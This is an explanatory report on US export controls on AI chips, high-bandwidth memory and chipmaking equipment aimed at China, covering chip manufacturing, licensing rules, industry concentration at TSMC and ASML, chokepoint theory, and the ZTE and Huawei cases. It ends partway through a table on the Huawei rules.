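# Chip Export Controls and Concentrated Chipmaking in the AI Competition Between the United States and China

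## How AI chips are made and how exports are licensed

The United States restricts sales to China of the chips that train and run advanced AI systems, the memory those chips use, and the machines that make them. It can do this because very few companies can make these products, and most are in the United States or friendly countries. A stage of production with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because a government with legal power over the suppliers can deny the product to other countries. China has responded by building up its own chip industry and restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals for which foreign manufacturers depend heavily on Chinese refineries.

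The United States aims to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power, or compute, needed to develop and deploy the most capable AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Whether the controls achieve this is disputed. In *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the Washington research institute CSIS judges progress limited and finds that the controls have sped up Beijing's drive to supply itself. Much of the dispute depends on which chip, stage of manufacture, customer and kind of licence is involved.

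### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California, sells AI hardware in units far larger than a single chip. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia describes a liquid-cooled system that connects 72 graphics processing units, or GPUs, with 36 central processors. The GPUs do most of the arithmetic, while the central processors run ordinary software and schedule the work. The parts of such a system have usually crossed several borders before it is switched on.

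Most AI chip design happens in the United States. Nvidia's engineers use software largely from American firms to lay out billions of transistors, the switches that do a chip's calculating. The Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, describes Nvidia as "fabless", meaning that it owns no chip factories. Nvidia relies instead on foundries, which are companies that manufacture chips to other companies' designs.

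TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, usually makes Nvidia's AI chips. The central process is lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon disc coated with a light-sensitive film. Other machines then etch away or add material following the pattern, and the cycle repeats for months, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that print with it. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process after a length, such as 7, 5 or 3 nanometres, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. A smaller number means that more transistors fit into the same area, so the chip can do more calculations with the same electricity.

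High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data quickly enough to keep a fast processor from sitting idle. Manufacturers stack thin memory chips and connect them with vertical wires, which give data a much wider path than ordinary memory does. Most HBM comes from South Korea, where SK hynix and Samsung make it. The other large supplier is Micron, an American company. In 2026, Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership with SK hynix to develop the next generation of HBM.

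Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base with much finer wiring than a circuit board. Taiwan does most of this work too. AI developers cannot use the processor and memory until they are packaged, so a shortage of packaging lines limits output just as a shortage of foundry capacity does. *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (ABC News, 2026) reports, citing S&P Global Market Intelligence, that foundry capacity, packaging and memory have all failed to keep pace with demand.

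Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks in Taiwan, Mexico and, increasingly, the United States. Nvidia describes its supply chain as concentrated in Asia and expanding into the United States and Latin America. The finished racks go to data centres, which need large supplies of electricity and cooling. The United States has the most data centres, but a rack can run in any country with enough power, which matters a good deal for export control.

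FDD Action, an advocacy group that wants Congress to tighten the controls, identifies logic chips (the processors), HBM and packaging in its *Secure Line Readout* (2026) as the components that will decide whether China catches up. The group sees limited American leverage over China's progress in building its own memory and packaging, and much more over its progress in making logic chips. Washington also has leverage over the memory China can buy, because HBM needs a US export licence.

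### Why AI needs chips in bulk

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called parameters. In training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicts each next piece of text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model to produce an answer is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

The arithmetic of training explains the appetite for chips. By a common rule of thumb it takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Take a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

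6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,800 years for this, while 20,000 such chips would need about ten weeks. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed. The work can be split among chips because most of it is multiplication that many chips can do at once, but they have to exchange results constantly. A developer therefore needs fast links between the chips as well as a large number of them.

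Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so one answer needs little compute, but serving hundreds of millions of people needs a lot. Memory speed also becomes a tighter limit than computing speed, because producing a token means reading the parameters out of memory. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill 1,000 gigabytes. At 6,500 gigabytes a second, a threshold in the US licence rules, reading them all once takes about 0.15 seconds. A single chip could therefore give one user only six or seven tokens a second, even if the whole model fitted in its memory. Operators work around this limit by splitting the model over many chips and serving many users with each read.

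The same advanced chips are used for training and inference, as CSIS notes, so a government that withholds them to slow the training of models also limits how many customers those models can serve. Training can also involve inference. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model on its own attempts at a task, and generating those attempts is inference. Capital spending by five big technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by ABC News, and the agency expected it to rise another 75% in 2026.

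### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on exports of commercial goods with military uses. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it cites in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rules cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends them to many goods made abroad with American technology or tools, so a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence.

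An exporter first finds the item's code on the Commerce Control List. Code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and HBM, 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips, and 3B001 covers much of the equipment for making chips. Each entry also lists BIS's reasons for controlling the item, such as national security, nuclear nonproliferation or regional stability. For most goods, the exporter checks those reasons against a chart of countries to see whether exporting to the destination requires a licence. For AI chips, the regulation itself, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, lists the destinations by group.

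Country Group D:5, the most important group for the chip rules, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and North Korea. BIS copies the group from the State Department's embargo list, and where the two differ, the State Department's version prevails, according to a note to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The chip rules treat Hong Kong as part of China and name Macau separately.

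According to Morrison Foerster, since November 19, 2026, the licence requirement for AI chips has covered Group D:5 and two wider groups, D:1 (national security) and D:4 (missile technology), plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS (2026) also requires a licence, wherever the customer is located, if its headquarters or ultimate parent company is in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany therefore needs a licence even when a German firm might not.

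### How BIS decides

A licence requirement obliges the exporter to apply for permission but does not ban the sale. The outcome depends largely on the review policy BIS applies to that kind of application. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Under a presumption of approval, they approve unless there is a strong reason to refuse. For a few goods, such as spacecraft parts bound for China, the policy is to deny the application.

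The license review policy can vary by recipient, even for the same product and destination. In the June 2026 text of the eCFR, HBM exports to China had a presumption of approval if the recipient had neither its headquarters nor a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, as with a South Korean firm that has a plant in China. Exports to Chinese companies had a presumption of denial. BIS can also change the policy without changing the license requirement. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain AI chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so exporters still had to apply for a license but had a better chance of getting one.

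### Named organisations and forbidden uses

Some export checks apply whatever the destination country. One is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. BIS began the list in February 1997 to keep goods out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and has since widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016). An organisation can be listed without having broken any rule. A committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally makes the listing decisions, according to BIS.

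Each entry on the Entity List has its own licence requirement and review policy, most commonly a presumption of denial. The requirement applies if the listed organisation takes part as buyer, freight forwarder, recipient or end user. It does not automatically extend to legally separate subsidiaries, which leaves a gap. In September 2025, BIS wrote an Affiliates Rule to cover firms at least half owned by listed entities, but then suspended it. BIS has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

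End-use rules depend on what the customer will do with the goods. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) set a presumption that license applications for military end uses in China and some other countries would be denied, and extended the control to fairly ordinary electronics and telecommunications goods. Such rules usually apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which in export law includes being aware that it is highly probable. An exporter who ignores warning signs can therefore still break the rules.

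Export controls are hard to apply to cloud computing because the customer never receives a chip. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule addresses cloud computing through the chips' end use. Exporters need a licence to ship the chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

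### Tariffs, sanctions and import bans

An export control governs goods leaving a country. Unlike a tariff, which is a tax anyone can pay to bring goods in, it cannot be satisfied by payment alone. Donald Trump blurred the difference in December 2025 by announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, a payment he called a tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the arrangement as permission to sell in exchange for payment, but the permission still takes the form of an export licence.

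Sanctions reach further than export controls, typically into money and property. The Treasury runs comprehensive embargoes against Cuba and Iran, and separate sanctions against named terrorists and drug traffickers. The Entity List is much narrower. BIS tells American companies that they may deal with a listed organisation, though with caution. It also says that its regulations do not in themselves forbid bank transfers to one unless the money is connected with an unlawful transaction. Import bans are imposed by the receiving country, and a US licence cannot override them.

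### One shipment

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders servers containing Nvidia's H200 from a supplier in California. The supplier must apply for a licence because the servers fall under 4A090 and China is a D:5 country. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require it to attach the purchase orders. The supplier also checks everyone involved against the Entity List and finds the buyer's freight forwarder in Hong Kong on it. Keeping that forwarder would probably lead to a denial, so the supplier hires another. It also looks for signs that the servers are meant for a military user and finds none.

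BIS now applies the review policy, which allows case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing speed and memory bandwidth. The H200 is below both limits, while Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips exceed them and would face a presumption of denial. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to Shanghai. The conditions in the Federal Register cap total shipments of the product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States. The Shanghai company must also screen its customers to keep unauthorised users from using the chips remotely. If BIS is satisfied that these requirements are met, it can issue the licence and the servers may leave, though Chinese customs officers can still turn them back.

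## How leading-edge chipmaking came to depend on a few companies

Refusing a licence for an AI chip hurts the buyer only if nobody beyond the reach of US law can sell an equivalent. In the 1980s, buyers who were refused a chip could usually find an equivalent elsewhere, because dozens of American, Japanese and European companies designed chips and made them in their own plants, and many could afford each new generation of manufacturing process.

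Morris Chang, who had spent most of his career at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987 with money mostly from Taiwan's government and the Dutch company Philips. TSMC made other companies' chips and sold none of its own, so a designer could hand over its plans without helping a competitor. A small company with a good design no longer had to raise the money for a plant. Nvidia, founded in 1993, designed its chips and had other companies make them.

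Separating chip design from manufacturing let more companies design chips but concentrated manufacturing in fewer companies. A foundry could fill an expensive plant with orders from hundreds of customers, while a company that made only its own chips needed enormous sales, as Intel had, to fill one.

### Why volume favours the leader

Developing a manufacturing process costs about the same however many wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a company sells. Suppose development costs $6 billion. A foundry that sells three million wafers needs $2,000 per wafer to recover that cost, while a rival that sells 300,000 needs $20,000. The rival can buy fewer machines because it makes fewer wafers, but it still has to do the research.

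The machines are expensive too. A standard EUV machine costs €170–200 million and the newest type around €350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. At those prices, 20 standard machines for one plant cost €3.4–4 billion, not counting any other equipment.

Volume also brings experience, which shows up in the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple model puts the yield at e^(−AD), where A is the area of the chip and D the number of defects per unit of area. For a large AI processor of 8 square centimetres:

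- at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield is e^(−1.6), or about 20%
- at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, it is e^(−0.8), or about 45%

Halving the number of defects more than doubles the output of working large AI chips, while the yield of a one-square-centimetre phone chip rises only from 82% to 90%. Designers reduce the losses by building in spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, but large AI chips still gain the most from fewer defects.

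Engineers reduce defects by making wafers, finding out what went wrong and adjusting the machines. This is slow because a wafer can take up to six months to pass through hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. ASML advertises that one of its inspection machines finds faults up to six weeks earlier than end-of-line electrical tests. A foundry with many more wafers in progress learns more each month, so its costs fall and it attracts more orders.

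Rivals dropped out as the cost of competing at the leading edge rose. GlobalFoundries, which had taken over the plants of the American chip company AMD, abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018. UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, stopped pursuing the leading edge at about the same time. Both still make chips with older processes. By 2023 TSMC dominated production below 7 nanometres, and only Samsung and Intel competed with it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

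Those two still compete with TSMC, and both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, when TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Reaching the market first has done little for their market position so far, and it matters less than being able to make millions of good chips. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue, across old and new processes, at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 65% in the second quarter of 2024. Samsung's share fell from 10% to 6% over the same period, and Counterpoint considers better yields on its 2-nanometre process the key to winning orders.

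### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

All three leading-edge manufacturers depend on the same company for their most advanced lithography machines. The size of the smallest feature a machine can print, CD, follows the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus it. The factor k₁ depends on the optics and the process, and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. With k₁ at 0.3, the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, can print features of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a standard EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 can print features of about 12 nanometres. The newest "High-NA" machines, with an NA of 0.55, can print features of about 7 nanometres.

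Chipmakers can print finer patterns with DUV machines by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made 7-nanometre chips this way. But each extra exposure adds steps and time, and creates another chance of misalignment.

No lamp or ordinary laser produces enough EUV light for a chip plant. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes a process in which a generator shoots droplets of molten tin, about 0.025 millimetres wide, through a chamber at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse then turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms lose many of their electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second.

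A curved mirror collects the light, while a flow of gas carries away tin debris that would otherwise ruin the mirror. The mirror typically lasts well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. The light has to travel through a near-vacuum because even air absorbs EUV light, according to TRUMPF's *What EUV lithography is*. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. The trade journalist van Gerven explains that each mirror needs many alternating layers a few nanometres thick, because no single layer reflects enough light. Even a good mirror loses about 30% of the light, and ten in a row leave less than 3%, so the source has to be very powerful.

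The mask, which holds the pattern for one layer of the chip, is also a mirror. Light reflects off it in the shape of the pattern, more mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size, and the light-sensitive film on the wafer records it. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next area. ASML's current standard model handles 220 wafers an hour.

### Why only ASML sells one

In the 1990s Intel led a group of American chipmakers that paid US national laboratories for early research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and ASML gained access to the results. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that then led the lithography market, never sold an EUV machine. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its EUV research. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, a Californian maker of light sources, and introduced its standard EUV platform, but chipmakers began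 mass production with EUV only near the end of the decade.

A second supplier would have to repeat much of this effort to compete for a few dozen machine sales a year against ASML, which spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. It would also need suppliers for the laser and optics, and ASML, a Dutch company, relies on German companies for both. TRUMPF developed the laser with ASML and the optics company Zeiss, according to TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin*. ASML buys all its critical optics from Carl Zeiss SMT under an exclusive arrangement, and the number of machines it can build depends on how many sets Zeiss can deliver. ASML warns investors that without Zeiss it would effectively have to stop doing business.

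### Design, equipment, memory and packaging

Nvidia leads AI chip design, with more than 85% of the AI chip market according to Edward Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026). Its competitors include AMD. Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres.

Part of Nvidia's lead comes from CUDA, the software platform that programmers have used since 2007 to run general calculations on its GPUs. Many AI developers have built years of code, tools and habits around it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that switching to another chip can mean rewriting software and retraining engineers even when the hardware is comparable. The barrier is lower for a company with enough engineers. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on its own chips.

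Chip designers buy most of their design software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but succeeded an American company. The programs simulate a circuit, lay it out and check that a foundry can make it. A newcomer would have to match these programs and then persuade TSMC or Samsung to support its tools for each new process.

Elsewhere in the plant, different companies lead at different steps. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell most of the machines that deposit and etch material. KLA, another American company, leads in inspection. Nikon and Canon still compete with ASML to sell DUV lithography machines.

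In HBM, SK hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Their positions can change quickly. SK hynix had 64% a year earlier, and TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in June that Samsung had been first to finish validating the next generation, HBM4, while SK hynix had run into delays. But Counterpoint's HBM figures list no fourth company, although CXMT of China supplied 10% of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory that goes into HBM stacks.

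TSMC leads advanced packaging for AI chips with a process called CoWoS, and has been expanding capacity to meet demand. Intel and Samsung have their own versions, and specialist packaging companies such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States do similar work. The wiring in these packages is far coarser than the circuits on a chip. In 2025 ASML shipped a new lithography machine for packaging that prints with 365-nanometre light, a wavelength chipmakers first used for their finest patterns decades ago.

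### Weaponized interdependence

None of these companies set out to give a government power over its rivals. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers a theory of how such power arises unintentionally. It treats the world economy as a network whose nodes are banks, companies and other organisations, and whose ties are the dealings between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because these offer more users, lower costs or more experience. Over time, a few nodes become hubs that everyone else finds hard to avoid.

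A state can exploit a hub by watching what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or by cutting others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions able to give the orders.

Their two main cases show why the institutions matter. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions, and the United States and its allies have used it both to gather information and to exclude banks. On the internet, the United States could collect huge amounts of data from American companies but had no comparable legal means of making them shut others out. For chips, it can do so through BIS and the foreign direct product rule. It also gets a modest panopticon effect, since officials learn from licence applications who is buying what.

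In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it gives. Washington has mostly used chip controls for purposes other than bargaining. Fishman describes them as a strategy of attrition, meant to contain China's technology rather than change Beijing's behaviour.

The theory also fits chips less well than bank messages. A bank benefits directly when other banks join SWIFT, because it can then reach them. A chip designer benefits from TSMC's other customers only indirectly, through lower costs and better yields, and has to compete with them for capacity. A government willing to lose enough money could therefore support a second foundry with only domestic customers, whereas a payment network with only domestic members would be of little use for international payments.

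Fishman calls some concentrated markets "false chokepoints" and gives the example of medical masks. The United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China in January 2020, and American hospitals ran short when China curbed exports. But within a year, US factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Fishman argues that a true chokepoint requires a near monopoly, no short-term substitutes, and much more pain for the target than for the country imposing the restriction.

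### Which layers are real chokepoints

Together, the two accounts suggest four questions about each layer: how few suppliers there are, how long it would take to replace them, which countries' laws apply to them, and how much denying supplies would harm the country that does it. The table applies these questions to a US attempt to deny supplies to China.

| Layer | Suppliers | Time to replace | Whose law | Cost of denial |
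|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, over 85% | Short for a chip design, longer for software | US | Low in a shortage, but may drive developers from CUDA |
| Design tools | Three companies sell most | Years, though old copies still run | US, and Germany for Siemens | Lost sales |
| EUV lithography | ASML only | Probably over a decade | Netherlands and US | Low while orders exceed capacity |
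| DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Years, and China owns many machines | Netherlands, Japan and, in part, US | High for ASML |
| Other equipment | A few for each step | Varies by step | Mainly US and Japan | High, with sales at risk to rivals |
| Leading-edge foundry | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Many years without EUV | Taiwan, South Korea and US | Low while plants are full |
| HBM | Three companies | Years | South Korea and US | Low in a shortage |
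| Advanced packaging | TSMC leads several others | Shorter | Taiwan, US and others, including China | Low, but so is the effect |

EUV lithography passes this test most clearly. ASML needs export licences for the machines under both Dutch and American law, and it can sell every one it makes to customers outside China. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (Euronews, 2026) reported that this was not enough to meet demand. By October 2026 the company was discussing orders for 2030. ASML's chief executive says Chinese lithography companies have made no significant progress, according to *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (Caixin, 2026). The chief executive has reason to play down competitors, but no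 Chinese company sells an EUV machine yet.

Export controls on DUV lithography give much less leverage, even though ASML leads there too. About 95% of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so stopping new sales would leave a large stock of machines in Chinese plants. Blocking sales is also expensive, because Chinese customers accounted for 29.1% of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, none of it for new EUV machines. China can also retaliate, since ASML's machines contain rare-earth magnets.

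The leading-edge foundries pass the test, largely because they have EUV machines and Chinese foundries do not. Market shares alone don't show this difference. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that SMIC has 5% of foundry revenue and is closing in on Samsung. But Samsung makes 2-nanometre chips, while SMIC earns most of its money from older processes. The foundry business as a whole would fail the test because so many countries have older plants. The United States also depends on TSMC, so a war over Taiwan would cut off American companies along with everyone else.

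High-bandwidth memory (HBM) can serve as a chokepoint as long as South Korea cooperates or US law can compel South Korean companies. Swings in market share show that customers can switch among the three suppliers, but switching doesn't help a buyer that all three refuse. The suppliers lose little by refusing China during a shortage. According to S&P Global (2026), analysts expected SK hynix's average price for conventional DRAM to rise 265% in 2026 as manufacturers moved capacity to HBM.

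Governments can block other equipment only by acting together. If the United States alone blocks an etching machine, Tokyo Electron may be able to sell a similar one. American companies would then lose the business, and the Chinese plant would still get built. Farrell and Newman's theory would predict this wherever hubs lie in several jurisdictions. The United States can still act alone on manufacturing steps where American companies have no close competitor, because a plant cannot run without every essential machine.

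Design software gives the United States partial leverage over Chinese chipmaking. US law covers the main suppliers, but Chinese engineers can keep using the software they already have for existing manufacturing processes, so cutting off access would hurt them mainly as they moved to new ones.

Nvidia's position is weaker than it looks. Fishman attributes American power over AI chips to Nvidia's market share, but Chinese companies can design AI processors too. They struggle to manufacture them in quantity at the leading edge and to obtain the memory. Nvidia's American competitors also rely on TSMC, so a buyer cut off from all of them would have to find a foundry as well as a designer. CUDA makes switching away from Nvidia slower and more expensive, but a government can require its companies to use domestic chips and bear the cost of rewriting the software.

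Packaging shortages have limited the supply of AI chips worldwide, but packaging is a poor chokepoint for export controls. Its machines are less specialised than those used to make the chips, and China has a large packaging industry.

These answers can change, partly because of the controls themselves. Chinese toolmakers once had to compete with better foreign machines for every order. When those machines are unavailable, the toolmakers gain customers who have no choice but to help them improve. Those customers also bring the volume and experience that built TSMC's lead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very loose ones allow persistent evasion. Farrell and Newman had seen signs of such a response by 2019. They wrote that Beijing appeared to begin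 a major reconsideration of its reliance on foreign chips after Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers in 2018.

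## Controls on single Chinese companies, 2015–2021

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies agreed through a committee called CoCom on which goods to withhold from communist countries, and any single member could block an exception. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is weaker. Its members, which include Russia, agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each government decides what to license.

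The US government could not count on other countries to refuse sales that it had refused. Until 2022, it mostly aimed its chip controls at particular Chinese organisations, for reasons including concerns about nuclear weapons and lying to investigators.

### Supercomputers, 2015

In February 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. The university had used American processors to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and US officials believed that China was using both in work on nuclear explosives, according to BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world, ran on Intel chips. BIS said it would review licence applications case by case, but the US government refused to let Intel supply the processors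 to upgrade Tianhe-2.

The refusal delayed the upgrade but did not keep China out of supercomputing. The university designed a replacement for the Intel chip, and in June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking with processors designed in China. The refusal cannot be the only cause of these advances, because a processor takes years to develop and Beijing had been calling for self-sufficiency in chips since 2006, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out. Four years after the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) still named the university among three organisations leading China's work on exascale computers, which perform 10¹⁸ operations a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) then listed seven more supercomputing bodies, including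 the chip designers Sunway Microelectronics and Phytium.

A supercomputer was a poor target for this kind of control because it needs only tens of thousands of processors, and a government that wants one for its weapons laboratories can pay whatever they cost. A phone company is more vulnerable because it needs many millions of processors a year, at a price its customers will accept.

### ZTE, 2018

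In March 2017 the telecoms company ZTE agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion for breaking US sanctions by shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea, and for obstructing the investigation. It also accepted a seven-year export ban, which BIS would suspend as long as ZTE complied with the settlement. ZTE then told BIS that it was disciplining the employees responsible, but it had paid them full bonuses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018).

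BIS activated the ban on April 15, 2018. The ban was a denial order, which is stricter than an Entity List entry, and it barred ZTE from taking part in any transaction covered by US export rules. American companies supplied an estimated 25–30% of the components in ZTE's products, according to a legal note on JD Supra. Meyer (2018) reported in *Too Many Jobs in China Lost* that within about four weeks ZTE had run out of parts from suppliers such as Qualcomm and Intel and had stopped its "major operating activities".

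Trump then announced on Twitter that he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. The Commerce Department had described the ban as unrelated to trade. Kevin Wolf, the former official who started the case, told the Financial Times he was "highly confident" that no president had ever intervened in a law-enforcement matter like this. The department lifted the ban in July. Under the new settlement, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior leadership, and accepted a BIS-chosen compliance team for ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). Members of Congress from both parties still wanted to reinstate the ban, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018).

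The action against ZTE was fairly effective as law enforcement, but it had no lasting effect on the company's supply of American chips. It may also have made later controls harder to enforce, because Chinese electronics companies had seen a large manufacturer stop work within a month and had good reason to stockpile.

### Huawei's listing, 2019

Huawei was bigger than ZTE and harder to cut off because its subsidiary HiSilicon designed many of its chips. On May 16, 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates, including HiSilicon, to the Entity List, with a presumption that export license applications would be denied. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives, as its main example of the grounds for the listing, an indictment that accused Huawei of violating sanctions on Iran. US officials also feared that Beijing could use Huawei's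 telecoms networks for spying, which Huawei denied.

BIS soon issued a temporary licence that let suppliers keep existing Huawei networks and phones working. American customers needed it too, as one trade group told BIS that up to a quarter of rural US carriers used Huawei equipment. BIS extended the licence several times and let it expire in August 2020.

The listing hurt Huawei's phone sales abroad, since Google could no longer supply its apps for new models. It did not stop Huawei from getting its own chips made. Consider a phone processor that HiSilicon designs in Shenzhen with American software. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, partly on American machines, and ships it to Huawei in China. The listing required a licence only for items "subject to" the US export regulations, and Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* gives four ways an item could fall into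 that class:

1. It is in the United States. The processor never goes there.
2. It is of US origin. TSMC made the processor in Taiwan.
3. It is foreign but contains more than a minimal share of controlled US content. This is the de minimis test.
4. It is the direct product of US technology controlled for national security reasons. This is the foreign direct product rule in its older form.

The de minimis test measures how much of a product's value comes from the controlled US content inside it. For most goods bound for China, the limit was 25%, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Expands Export Restrictions on Huawei, Extends Temporary General License* (2020). If a $50 processor contains $3 of controlled US content, the share is 6% and the processor passes. An American etching machine adds nothing to this share, even if it shaped every layer of the chip, because it stays in the plant.

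Whether the foreign direct product rule applies depends on how a product was made. In 2019 the rule applied only if the US technology, the foreign product and the destination all met its conditions, and an ordinary phone processor was not sensitive enough to be covered. TSMC could therefore keep supplying Huawei without a licence. Foreign manufacturers in general could use American equipment to make most products without being subject to US controls, as Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Introduces Significant Restrictions on Huawei* (2020) explains.

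### The foreign direct product rule, 2020

On May 15, 2020, BIS wrote a version of the rule for Huawei alone. It dropped the question of how sensitive the chip was. The text in the Federal Register (2020) leads to three questions about the same processor:

1. Did Huawei or a listed affiliate produce or develop the design? HiSilicon did.
2. Does the foundry use essential equipment that is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software? TSMC does.
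3. Does the seller know that the chip is going to Huawei or a listed affiliate? TSMC does, because Huawei ordered it.

TSMC now needed a US licence, and BIS would presumably refuse it. The chip's 6% US content made no difference.

When a company asked what "essential" meant, BIS answered that the word covered any of the specified equipment used at any stage of production, including inspection and testing. To avoid the rule, a foundry such as TSMC would have had to remove all such equipment from its production line, and no leading-edge foundry could operate without it.

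The May rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy a processor designed by another foreign company, such as MediaTek of Taiwan, even if TSMC made it on the same machines it had used for Huawei's designs. This put American chip companies at a disadvantage, because their own products needed licences. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule to chips "no matter from whose design" (*Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*, 2020). From then on a supplier needed a licence if Huawei took any part in the transaction, or if the chip would go into something that Huawei made or bought.

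| Chip for Huawei | From May 2019 | From May 2020 | From August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
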